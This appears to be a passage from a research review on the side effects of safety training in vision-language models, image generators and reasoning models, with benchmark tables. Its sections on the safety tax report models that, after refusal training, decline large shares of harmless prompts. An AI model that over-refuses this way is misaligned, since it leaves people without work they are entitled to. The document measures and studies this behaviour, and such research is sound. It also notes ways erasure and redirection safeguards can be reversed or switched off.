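Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* while comparing Safe-CLIP with their own model, HySAC, which doesn't try to remove the difference between safe and unsafe content. HySAC uses hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows very quickly with distance from the centre. This makes it convenient for hierarchies, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out.

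HySAC treats an unsafe item as a special case of its harmless partner. Training places harmless captions nearest the centre, followed by harmless pictures, unsafe captions and unsafe pictures. Another loss penalises an unsafe caption that falls outside a cone extending outward from the harmless picture, so the two should lie in roughly the same direction. To answer an unsafe query safely, the system moves the query's vector straight toward the centre until it reaches the harmless region. This should preserve the query's subject because the vector's direction stays the same.

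The table shows how often the top result was correct on ViSU's test set. The last two rows use a mixed pool of safe and unsafe items.

| Query and correct result | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | HySAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe caption to its own unsafe picture | 73.1 | 58.0 | 81.4 |
| Unsafe picture to its own unsafe caption | 72.8 | 56.0 | 82.2 |
| Harmless caption to its own picture | 36.8 | 45.9 | 49.8 |
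| Unsafe caption to its harmless partner | 2.0 | 8.0 | 30.5 |
| Unsafe picture to its harmless partner | 4.6 | 19.1 | 42.1 |

Safe-CLIP got better at matching harmless captions with their pictures but about 15 percentage points worse at matching unsafe ones. It lost some ability to tell unsafe items apart, but there was no general collapse, because its accuracy stayed well above the 0.02% expected from guessing among 5,000 test items.

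The loss is about what one would expect from redirection. Unsafe images are easy to match with their captions because a generator made them from those captions. The harmless images are real photographs, which fit their captions more loosely. If every unsafe item moved exactly to its harmless partner's original position, unsafe items would become as hard to match as harmless ones, and the score would fall from 73.1% to 36.8%. Safe-CLIP scores 58.0%, between the two. More complete redirection could therefore mean a larger loss on this measure, even though every item has its own target.

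HySAC avoids the trade-off and scores higher than the original CLIP, but this doesn't show that hyperbolic space adds knowledge, because HySAC, unlike Safe-CLIP, was trained directly to match ViSU's unsafe captions with their pictures. Its safety depends on moving the query. Without the loss that puts unsafe captions in the harmless pictures' cones, unsafe captions retrieved their harmless partner only 1.4% of the time.

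The gap between regions can be narrow. Using only distance from the centre, HySAC correctly classified 99.5% of a set of nude images as unsafe at a threshold of 0.52, but 59.6% at 0.54. Poppi and colleagues report that zero-shot classification, a measure of general recognition, "only partially deteriorated".

Because HySAC keeps its unsafe knowledge, someone could use it to move a query outward, toward unsafe content, as easily as inward, toward safe content. The researchers therefore planned to release HySAC without the code for moving outward. Stable Diffusion would also need changes before it could use HySAC's vectors.

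### Labelling pictures and captions separately

Safe-CLIP treats every generated picture as unsafe, but a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. In the check of ViSU described above, participants judged only 73.2% of the supposedly unsafe pictures to be unsafe, so Safe-CLIP would have redirected the rest unnecessarily.

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, addressed this with a new dataset of 195,000 groups in which pictures and captions have separate safety labels. Both the picture and the caption were unsafe in only 52.3% of the generated pairs. Only the caption was unsafe in 30.5%, only the picture in 8.4%, and neither in 8.8%. ShieldCLIP holds the safe items in place and redirects only the unsafe ones. When both are unsafe, it also trains the model to match the caption to its own picture more closely than to the other unsafe pictures in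 the batch, which helps to keep unsafe items distinct from one another.

Their zero-shot tests used six image collections, so the results aren't comparable with the 11-collection averages above. The final row is the plain average of the other six.

| Accuracy (%) | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 64.0 |
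| SUN-397 (scenes) | 63.6 | 54.2 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 88.1 | 74.8 | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 74.8 | 64.4 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Imagenette (ten easy classes) | 99.7 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| Average | 80.2 | 73.4 | 77.1 | 78.6 |

Safe-CLIP lost about 7 points here, compared with 22 in Yousaf and colleagues' tests. How much a model loses in safety training depends on which abilities a researcher measures. Safe-CLIP lost 13 points on telling dishes apart and none on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes.

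ShieldCLIP beat SafeR-CLIP on five of the six collections even though it pulls unsafe items toward fixed partners, as Safe-CLIP does. This fits the earlier finding that fixed partners caused only a small part of the damage. But ShieldCLIP's partners may also be better matched, because the researchers drew each unsafe concept at random from the 50 that CLIP rated most similar to the original caption. Poppi and colleagues measured the separate effects of the new data and the new method on safety, but not on accuracy.

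Keeping unsafe items distinct seems to have helped safety too. Without the loss that matches unsafe captions with their own pictures, unsafe pictures from ViSU returned a harmful caption 30.7% of the time instead of 22.6%. When the researchers replaced every loss that pushes items apart with one that only pulls partners together, unsafe captions never returned a harmful picture, but unsafe pictures always returned a harmful caption, and Stable Diffusion's pictures no longer fitted their prompts well. They call this solution degenerate. It looks like the kind of collapse that pushing items apart is meant to prevent, although they didn't measure the spread of the vectors.

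### Conflicting safety results

ShieldCLIP is usually the safest model in its own paper's tests. When the queries were unsafe captions from the new dataset, the top result was harmful 95.2% of the time with CLIP, 62.9% with Safe-CLIP, 32.1% with HySAC, 21.0% with SafeR-CLIP and 3.5% with ShieldCLIP.

Some of *ShieldCLIP*'s figures for rival methods conflict with the original reports. For searches that start from real nude images, *ShieldCLIP* reports a harmful rate of 70.3% for SafeR-CLIP, while Yousaf and colleagues measured 10.7%. The candidate captions may have differed, since the two papers also disagree about the original CLIP (65.6% and 94.1%). HySAC's figures are even harder to reconcile. *ShieldCLIP* reports that HySAC returned harmful captions for 74.9% of ViSU's unsafe pictures, but in HySAC's own paper the model returned the correct harmless caption for 42.1% of them, so at most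 57.9% could have received harmful ones. *ShieldCLIP*'s test may have moved the queries differently, or not at all.

The ranking also changes when the encoders are used in an image generator. FID measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. On ordinary prompts, Stable Diffusion's FID was 14.7 with the original text encoder, 15.7 with Safe-CLIP, 17.8 with ShieldCLIP and 25.4 with SafeR-CLIP. SafeR-CLIP therefore did the most damage here, although it preserved more zero-shot accuracy than Safe-CLIP. This may be because Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder's vector for every token, whereas zero-shot classification uses a single vector for the whole caption. On a different set of ordinary prompts, Yousaf and colleagues found that pictures matched the prompts slightly better with SafeR-CLIP than with Safe-CLIP, at 0.234 against 0.231.

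## Removing concepts from image generators

Safe-CLIP can make an image generator safer by replacing its text encoder. Concept erasure usually retrains the generator instead, so that a prompt naming a forbidden concept produces something else. Researchers have used it to remove nudity, artists' styles and classes of objects. A model trained to stop drawing horses may also get worse at drawing donkeys, and the size of that loss depends partly on what the model is trained to draw instead of horses.

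### How a prompt steers the picture

A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it in each of about 50 steps until a picture remains. At each step, it predicts the noise ε(x, c) in the current image x, given the prompt c. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, where each part of the image gathers information from the prompt's words. Other layers pass information only between parts of the image.

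The model also predicts the noise for an empty prompt, ε(x), and then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

ε(x) + α( ε(x, c) − ε(x) ), with α greater than 1.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced an early erasure method, ESD, that reverses this difference for one concept. If ε₀ is the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model, ESD trains the new model toward

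ε(x, c) = ε₀(x) − η( ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x) ).

The new response to "horse" is the old response to an empty prompt, pushed away from horses with strength η. For the same noisy image, the targets for two erased concepts a and b differ by −η( ε₀(x, a) − ε₀(x, b) ). At η = 0, every erased concept has the same target, the old response to the empty prompt. At η = 1, ESD's usual setting, the targets are as far apart as the original predictions, so ESD is not strictly many-to-one.

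Gandikota and colleagues trained ten models, each to erase one of ten easily recognised classes of object. On average, a classifier recognised the erased class in 12.6% of the pictures meant to show it, down from 78.2%. Accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. When the target was nudity, raising the strength of erasure, η, from 1 to 10 removed 92% of nude images instead of 83%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

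### Relatives, look-alikes and stray colours

The ten classes include churches, golf balls and French horns, which have little in common, so the test missed damage to closely related concepts. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench to measure that damage. The benchmark has over 100 concepts and checks, for example, whether erasing cats stops a model from drawing tigers, erasing Van Gogh stops it from imitating Cézanne, or erasing the sun stops it from drawing the moon. The table shows the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the intended concept. The last column covers the erased objects themselves, where lower is better.

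| Method | Look-alike objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts | Erased objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 | 41.8 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 | 15.6 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 | 24.5 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 | 8.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 | 8.7 |

UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights in a single calculation, did the least damage but also removed the least. The other methods did the most damage to the model's ability to imitate artists similar to those removed. Damage to sibling concepts, such as guppies after the removal of goldfish, could be as severe. Accuracy on sibling concepts was 36.7% with Receler, compared with 92.1% for the original model.

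Measuring recognition alone understates the damage. After UCE erased cats, pictures of similar animals scored 72 out of 100 for freedom from visible flaws, down from 88. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures also tended to prefer those from the original model to those from the model edited with UCE.

Erasing a concept can also make a model apply attributes to the wrong object. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) tested six erasure methods on 79 everyday objects combined with sizes, colours and materials. Accuracy on concepts that should have been unaffected fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, and it fell most for concepts closest to the erased one. Models with "blue couch" erased could no longer draw a blue chair. When a prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, a model with benches erased drew a wooden bird. Across such prompts,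 the other object took on the erased object's attribute in 52% to 61% of pictures, compared with 35% before erasure.

### Near and distant targets

A single linear layer shows why both the erased word's relatives and the choice of target matter. Suppose the layer turns a word's vector e, of length 1, into an instruction We for the image, and training moves that instruction toward a target v. One gradient step of size s on the loss ½‖We − v‖² changes the instruction for another word e' by

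s (e · e') (v − We).

The disturbance to another word is its overlap with the edited word times the distance from the edited word's instruction to the target. Suppose "English springer" overlaps by 0.9 with "English setter" and by 0.1 with "garbage truck", and its instruction is 1 away from another spaniel's and 5 away from an empty prompt's. A full step (s = 1) toward the other spaniel moves the setter's instruction by 0.9 and the truck's by 0.1, while a full step toward the empty prompt moves them by 4.5 and 0.5.

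In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion one at a time and tested the effect on 25 classes in five families, such as dogs and vehicles. Erasing the English springer mainly worsened the model's images of other dogs. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells), which the model drew worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model had drawn these two correctly only about 60% of the time, so weak abilities may be especially easy to lose.

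The researchers then chose one concept from each family and tried seven targets for it. A synonym did the least damage but also erased the least. Among the other targets, a close relative did the least damage, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. An unrelated object did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Giving a concept its own target therefore protects its neighbours only if that target is also nearby. This is stronger evidence than SafeR-CLIP's small gain from nearest targets, because the experiment compares several kinds of target for the same concept.

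Bui and colleagues' method, AGE, chooses the target automatically. During training, it searches for the target, or blend of targets, that maximises the sum of two terms. The first is the distance between the new model's response to the erased concept and the old model's response to the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is how much training has disturbed the target itself, which favours related concepts. Training then lowers both terms.

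In the main test, each method erased five of the ten easily recognised classes at once. The table shows how often a classifier's five best guesses omitted the erased classes and how often they included the kept ones.

| Method | Erased classes missing (%) | Kept classes recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.4 | 97.6 |
| UCE | 100.0 | 49.5 |
| ESD | 88.9 | 56.1 |
| MACE | 97.6 | 72.8 |
| AP | 96.1 | 79.9 |
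| AGE | 95.7 | 95.6 |

AP, an earlier method from the same group, already protects the concepts that erasure disturbs most. The 16-point gap between AP and AGE is therefore a fairer measure of how much choosing the target helps than the 46-point gap between UCE and AGE. But the kept classes are not closely related to the erased ones, so the table can't show whether a model could still generate tigers after AGE erased cats.

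UCE preserved the most in EraseBench but the least here, where it had to remove five classes instead of one concept and erased far more. Rankings of erasure methods may partly reflect how aggressively each group of researchers applied them.

Other papers also find that the distance between a concept and its target matters. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) attributes collateral damage to the large weight changes that distant targets require, and *CoreUnlearn* (2026) links a larger initial distance to worse preservation. *SELECT* (2025) reports that concepts differ in how sensitive they are to the choice of target, so no fixed target suits them all.

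Amara and colleagues had less success with chosen targets. When they replaced Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and Grumpy Cat with "Internet meme", the models still drew related concepts poorly. However, both targets are broad categories rather than closely related concepts, and the evidence consists of sample pictures. The researchers also added animals such as tigers and panthers to the concepts that training should preserve. As they added more, the models drew those animals better, but the erased cat gradually reappeared.

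### Moving the prompt and leaving the generator alone

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRedir*, avoid retraining the generator. At each step, a detector examines the prompt, the half-formed picture and the step number. If it finds unsafe content, a second network shifts the vector p of each token in the prompt:

p' = p + α ‖p‖ · mΔ / ‖mΔ‖.

Here Δ points toward safer content, α sets the size of the shift, and the mask m is meant to be near zero for harmless words. As written, the division cancels m unless m is almost exactly zero, so the mask can only switch the shift on or off for each token, and any finer control must come from α.

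The network learns from pairs of prompts that differ only in the unsafe concept. Training should therefore move a prompt for a naked woman by a waterfall toward one for a clothed woman by the same waterfall. This makes the mapping many-to-many, since different unsafe prompts have different safe targets.

SafeRedir removed nudity from 99.8% of test pictures, Van Gogh's style from 97.0% and churches from 96.8%. Liu and colleagues also tested Safe-CLIP as the text encoder, which removed nudity from only 65.5%. On prompts for nude people, pictures made with SafeRedir still showed a person 95.6% of the time, close to the original model's 96.6%, compared with 61% for Receler. In a simpler version of SafeRedir with a fixed shift, doubling the shift from 1.5 to 3 raised removal from 88.0% to 99.9% but worsened the pictures' FID from 107 to 201.

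Because the weights stay the same, any prompt that the detector lets through should produce the original picture. Safe prompts can be affected only by false alarms, which are most likely when a prompt resembles an unsafe one. The main tests don't cover related concepts as systematically as EraseBench does. The generator also retains the unsafe concepts, so anyone who controls the software could switch the protection off.

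### Merged representations or a changed link to words

If a model draws donkeys poorly after horses are erased, its internal states for the two animals may have merged, or it may still be able to draw donkeys but no longer respond correctly to the word. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could add noise to photographs of donkeys and measure how well the model predicts that noise with an empty prompt, before and after erasure. A larger error after erasure would mean that the damage extends beyond the model's response to the word. A probe trained to separate horses from donkeys in the image layers would then show whether the states had merged. Neither EraseBench nor Saha and colleagues' tests include these measurements, but several results provide indirect evidence.

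Some of the damage involves the link between words and images. When Gandikota and colleagues retrained only the cross-attention layers, removing Van Gogh's style barely affected other artists' styles. Retraining the other layers instead removed traces of Van Gogh from many artists' styles. Saha and colleagues' attention maps show a changed link more directly. After the bench disappeared, the word "wooden" acted on the part of the picture containing the bird. The model could still represent wood and birds, but it combined them wrongly.

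*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes avoiding a concept from losing the ability to draw it. The researchers gave edited models other cues, such as an unfinished picture from the original model. Models edited with UCE or with ESD's cross-attention version often completed the erased concept, which suggests they had been avoiding it. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the concept's images unlikely, left far fewer traces of the concept in most tests. It also reduced accuracy on unrelated concepts to 52%, compared with 75% for UCE. But an unfinished picture already contains some of the missing information, so completing it doesn't prove that the whole ability survived.

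The same caution applies to *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026). Shi, Wei and colleagues took internal signals for 13 concepts from the original model and added them to models edited with six erasure methods. Erased objects and nudity often returned, while most artists' styles and copyrighted characters did not. Random signals of the same size rarely had any effect, so the edited models could still respond specifically to the concept signals. But those signals carried information about the concepts, and some pictures showed only a concept's textures or parts.

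Much of the similarity between related concepts exists before erasure starts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) found that in the unedited model, 27% of the internal states for castles lay close to those of neighbouring concepts, compared with 89% for dogs. STEREO, an especially thorough erasure method, scored 32 out of 100 for preserving neighbours when it erased castles, but only 2 when it erased dogs. None of the 13 methods tested combined strong erasure with strong preservation of neighbours.

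The choice of neighbours exaggerates the pattern. The neighbours for dogs included puppies and labradors, which a model with dogs removed shouldn't draw at all. Castles are a fairer case. STEREO did heavy damage there despite the small overlap, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

The similarity may also come from outside the text encoder. In FLUX, a newer generator, the encoder showed no measurable overlap between any of five concepts and their neighbours, yet erasing a concept still selectively damaged its neighbours. The retrained parts of a generator may therefore already treat related concepts alike, so a change meant for one spreads to the others without first merging them.

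## Reasoning accuracy after safety training

Erasing a concept from an image generator mostly damages related concepts, but safety training can also damage abilities that have no obvious link to harm. Some reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, get much worse at mathematics and science after learning to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this loss the safety tax.

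### One thought for every harmful request

Huang and colleagues mainly studied s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen-32B-Instruct that had learned to reason from worked examples. They fine-tuned all of its weights on 1,000 harmful requests in five passes, and compared two kinds of training response. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" SafeChain responses discuss the particular request for several paragraphs before declining it.

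The table shows the percentage of correct answers on competition problems (AIME24), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and other maths problems (MATH500). The last column shows the percentage of harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
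| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal lowered the model's accuracy by 31 points on average, and training on SafeChain lowered it by 7. The pattern was similar on GPQA for two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of each by about 15 points, while SafeChain lowered it by 1 point for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 8 for LIMO.

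The two datasets differ in much more than variety, so this isn't purely a comparison of one target with many. SafeChain's reasoning is far longer, so most of what the model learns to predict is ordinary reasoning prose. That reasoning also comes from a relative of the DeepSeek model that lost only 1 point, and Huang and colleagues suspect this is why the loss was so small. DirectRefusal adds its fixed line of reasoning to existing refusals, whose wording varies with the request, so only the reasoning is the same for every request.

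The resulting models also weren't equally safe. After SafeChain, s1.1-32B still gave harmful answers to 31% of the prompts, and LIMO became no safer. SafeChain's smaller loss of reasoning accuracy may be partly due to weaker safety training.

Neither dataset included harmless requests, so every DirectRefusal example trained the model to stop reasoning after one sentence, and none contained a problem that needed more thought.

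### The same refusals in the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source of the training text matters. In its method, DGR, a model rewrites the safety responses in its own words and is then trained on the result. The paper applies DGR to DirectRefusal and to two datasets that include reasoning about each request, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The table gives s1.1-7B's average accuracy on four benchmarks, which was 57.8% before safety training.

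| Dataset | Original wording | Reworded by the model |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |

All six models gave safe responses to at least 96% of prompts on the main safety tests. R1-ACT reduced accuracy nearly as much as DirectRefusal did, so reasoning about the particular request didn't prevent the loss.

Rewording DirectRefusal recovered 30 of the 39 lost points. In the published example, the fixed line becomes "For safety, I must not answer this question", which is just as short and general. The prompt for rewriting the reasoning contains only the old line, not the user's request, so the new line could hardly be more specific. Most of the loss therefore can't come from the lack of request-specific reasoning. However, rewording may have made the phrasing somewhat more varied, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect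 of variety from that of likelihood.

Xie and colleagues favour likelihood as the explanation. They argue that text from an outside source pulls a model further from its usual way of responding, and NEST's developers make a similar argument about stock refusals. Rewording also worked with QLoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model then responded safely to 98.7% of prompts and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting point. So a model can learn to refuse nearly all harmful requests without losing reasoning accuracy. The QLoRA run with the original wording is a poor comparison, because its scores on the three main safety tests were identical to those of the model before safety training.

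The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. Training on DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's MATH500 accuracy by 43 points in Huang and colleagues' experiment but by only 18 in Xie and colleagues', although both used the same learning rate and number of passes over the data.

### Training on the model's own reasoning about harm

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) have the model write the safety reasoning from scratch. Their method, ThinkSafe, places an instruction to refuse before each harmful request and collects the model's reasoning and reply. A guard model removes unsafe responses, and the researchers then train the original model on the rest, leaving out the instruction. The training data also includes the model's normal answers to harmless requests.

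The theory behind ThinkSafe shows what a fixed target costs. Let p be the model's original distribution over responses to a prompt, α the probability that a response passes the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution p restricted to responses that pass. For any target distribution r that contains only passing responses,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺),

where KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second. The first term is unavoidable. The second is zero only when r equals p⁺, so the smallest possible change is to keep the model's own safe responses in their original proportions.

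If a quarter of a model's responses to a prompt are safe, training it to give only safe responses requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least −log 0.25, or about 1.4. Training it to always give a fixed refusal that it would originally give once in 100,000 attempts requires −log 0.00001, or about 11.5. The divergence is larger because the refusal was so unlikely, not because it is used on many prompts. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that reasoning survives, so experiments are still needed to test the argument.

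Lee and colleagues compared methods on the Qwen3 family, using LoRA, which also trains a small set of added weights. Each cell shows average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks, followed in brackets by the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused.

| Qwen3 size | Original | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | SafePath | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 45.0 (5.2) | 40.6 (83.6) | 39.9 (0.0) | 41.7 (22.4) | 44.3 (4.4) | 44.0 (6.4) |
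| 1.7B | 64.9 (1.2) | 64.0 (61.6) | 60.9 (1.6) | 65.0 (10.8) | 64.6 (1.2) | 64.4 (2.0) |
| 4B | 74.5 (0.8) | 74.3 (32.0) | 73.9 (2.0) | 74.6 (6.8) | 75.9 (1.6) | 77.2 (2.8) |
| 8B | 76.1 (0.4) | 78.0 (37.6) | 78.7 (1.2) | 78.6 (6.8) | 78.6 (1.2) | 78.4 (1.2) |
| 14B | 82.6 (1.6) | 81.8 (35.2) | 79.1 (1.2) | – | – | 82.1 (2.4) |
| 32B | 82.7 (1.6) | 82.4 (39.2) | 79.8 (0.8) | – | – | 82.9 (4.4) |

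DirectRefusal lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 44.95% to 40.62% and led it to refuse 83.6% of harmless prompts. The larger models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and the 8B model improved. The share of harmless prompts refused also fell with model size at first but stayed above 30%, so a model can refuse far too often and still reason about as well as before.

SafeChain reduced accuracy more than DirectRefusal did at five of the six model sizes, whereas Huang and colleagues found the opposite. The amount of training may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples from each dataset. Lee and colleagues trained on 40,000 SafeChain examples for three passes and 1,000 DirectRefusal examples for five, so their SafeChain training used 24 times as many examples, counting repeats. SafeChain's low over-refusal is also less impressive because it made the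 4B model more harmful. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, SafeChain raised that model's rate of harmful answers from 38% to 44%, while ThinkSafe lowered it to 10%.

Training on varied reasoning can greatly reduce a model's accuracy if the reasoning comes from the wrong model. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on safety data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size, its reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points. STAR-1's responses were less likely under Qwen3-1.7B than ThinkSafe's, with a perplexity of 7.35 compared with 1.55. Yet training on 1,000 STAR-1 examples didn't reduce its accuracy, so likelihood doesn't fully explain the loss either.

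SafePath provides the best evidence that a fixed target needn't harm reasoning. It trains a model to begin its reasoning about every harmful request with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the response free. This target is many-to-one, but it doesn't train the model to stop thinking. None of the Qwen3 models tested lost as much as a point of accuracy with SafePath. With its usual 400 examples, SafePath barely improved safety, but a version trained on ThinkSafe's much larger set of prompts cut Qwen3-8B's harmful answers on HarmBench from 35% to 22%. That model's reasoning score was 78.4%, again above its score before training.

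### Varied reasoning and over-refusal

Request-specific reasoning doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal either. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on XSTest. The original refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts, the SafePath version 41.2% and the STAR-1 version 36.4%. STAR-1's reasoning typically runs to four to eight paragraphs and quotes the relevant safety policy, so its high refusal rate can't be due to a single stock thought.

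STAR-1 can cause severe over-refusal, but other measurements show that it doesn't always. For the same original model, Lee and colleagues report refusal rates of 0% with SafePath and 2.4% with STAR-1. *STAR-S* (2026) reports a rise from 10.4% to 14.4% when a related 14-billion-parameter model trains on STAR-1. By contrast, Xie and colleagues found that s1.1-7B went from refusing none of the prompts to refusing about half. Some of the difference may come from scoring, and some from Lee and colleagues' use of LoRA, which usually changes a model less than full fine-tuning does.

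A model trained on its own reasoning can still refuse safe requests if the training data contains only refusals. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. They used about 40,000 harmful political prompts, each paired with a refusal the model had written itself. Harmful answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%. When the same model was trained with ThinkSafe, which also includes harmless requests, it refused only 1.2% of the safe prompts.

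López-Ávila and colleagues then added about 5,000 harmless prompts, each paired with a harmful prompt on the same subject. A typical pair consists of a question about the role Australia's border force played in a refugee policy and a request for a text condemning the force. On 1,539 new pairs, the model's refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% for the harmless prompts and from 91.9% to 87.7% for the harmful ones.

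The model's d′, which measures how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones, rose from about 1.8 to 2.9, so the change was more than a lower threshold for refusing. Borderline examples taught the model to use a distinction that it had been applying poorly. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that refusals spread to harmless prompts that affect training in similar ways to harmful ones.

The benefit was mostly limited to similar prompts. In a related comparison, adding harmless counterparts hardly changed the XSTest results. General harmless examples helped more on XSTest, especially when the model had written the answers itself. Replacing answers from an outside source with the model's own cut XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in harmful answers. López-Ávila and colleagues didn't test mathematics or science, so the study doesn't show whether borderline examples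 also reduce the safety tax.

### Lost ability or early stopping

A model that refuses a maths problem, or stops thinking after one sentence, gets the same score as one that can no longer do the maths. Some of Xie and colleagues' results suggest that stopping early lowers scores. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Random guessing would score higher, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. R1-ACT's harmful examples end with a fixed closing statement and an empty answer, and the model may have learned to copy this ending.

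Xie and colleagues also found that models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on safety phrases from their training data when answering XSTest. They use this to explain why the DirectRefusal models' answers to maths problems differed so much from the original model's. If this explanation is right, the models were refusing some of the maths problems, but Xie and colleagues don't report how often.

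Xie and colleagues limited each response, including its reasoning, to 5,000 tokens. This could have cut off long but correct reasoning, so some failures may have occurred because the reasoning was too long rather than too short. Lee and colleagues allowed over 32,000 tokens and found much smaller losses in accuracy, but they also used different models and a lighter training method.

Direct evidence on reasoning length is scarce. In one example from Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B found a Spanish swear word after a long attempt to recall one. The SafeChain version's reasoning was about half as many words long and reached the wrong conclusion that no such word existed. A single example can't show whether shorter reasoning caused the error.

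Lee and colleagues tested the effect of removing the reasoning from refusals in the training data. They kept the full reasoning in answers to harmless requests, but accuracy still fell from 77.2% to 57.8% in Qwen3-4B, though only from 44.0% to 42.0% in Qwen3-0.6B. The researchers suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts a model's usual reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen3-4B skipped its reasoning on the test problems or reasoned badly.

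Repeated sampling could help to separate these possibilities. Suppose a model originally solves a problem in 90% of attempts, and after safety training it gives up at random 60% of the time but otherwise reasons as well as before. Its average accuracy falls to 36%, but its chance of solving the problem at least once in eight attempts is still

1 − (1 − 0.36)⁸ ≈ 0.97.

If average accuracy fell sharply after safety training but the model still solved almost as many problems at least once in eight attempts, that would suggest the ability had survived. Lee and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem but report only average accuracy. Comparing the two measures would still miss an intact ability if the model refused the same problems every time.

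Researchers could address that case by starting the model's response with a few neutral sentences of reasoning about the problem and letting it continue. These sentences shouldn't contain any steps toward the solution, and the original model should receive them too, since they might help any model. If accuracy returned to its original level, the model had probably just learned to stop. If accuracy stayed low, researchers could then briefly retrain the model on worked solutions, alongside a model that never had reasoning training for comparison. None of these studies includes such a recovery test.

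## Loss of varied answers and of other viewpoints

Post-trained models give a narrower range of answers than their base models to requests that have many good answers, such as a request for a story or for advice on a divisive question. This narrowing matters less for maths problems, which usually have one right answer. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared base and post-trained models on tasks that call for unpredictability. When asked for random numbers, the post-trained models favoured 7. They became almost fully predictable in some positions of games such as rock-paper-scissors, and their creative writing tended to be pleasant but less original. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that base models came closest to human authors in how predictable their text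 was.

Such comparisons reflect every change made between the base model and the finished one, not just safety training, so they can't show how much of the narrowing safety training causes.

### How a small preference takes over

Some of the narrowing follows from the training objective itself. Reinforcement learning from human preferences usually maximises

average reward − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base),

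where the second term penalises the model π for moving away from the original model π_base. A larger β means a weaker penalty. (The β in the DPO loss given earlier is the reciprocal of this one.) If the model could set the probability of every answer freely, the best solution would be

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO aims at the same solution.

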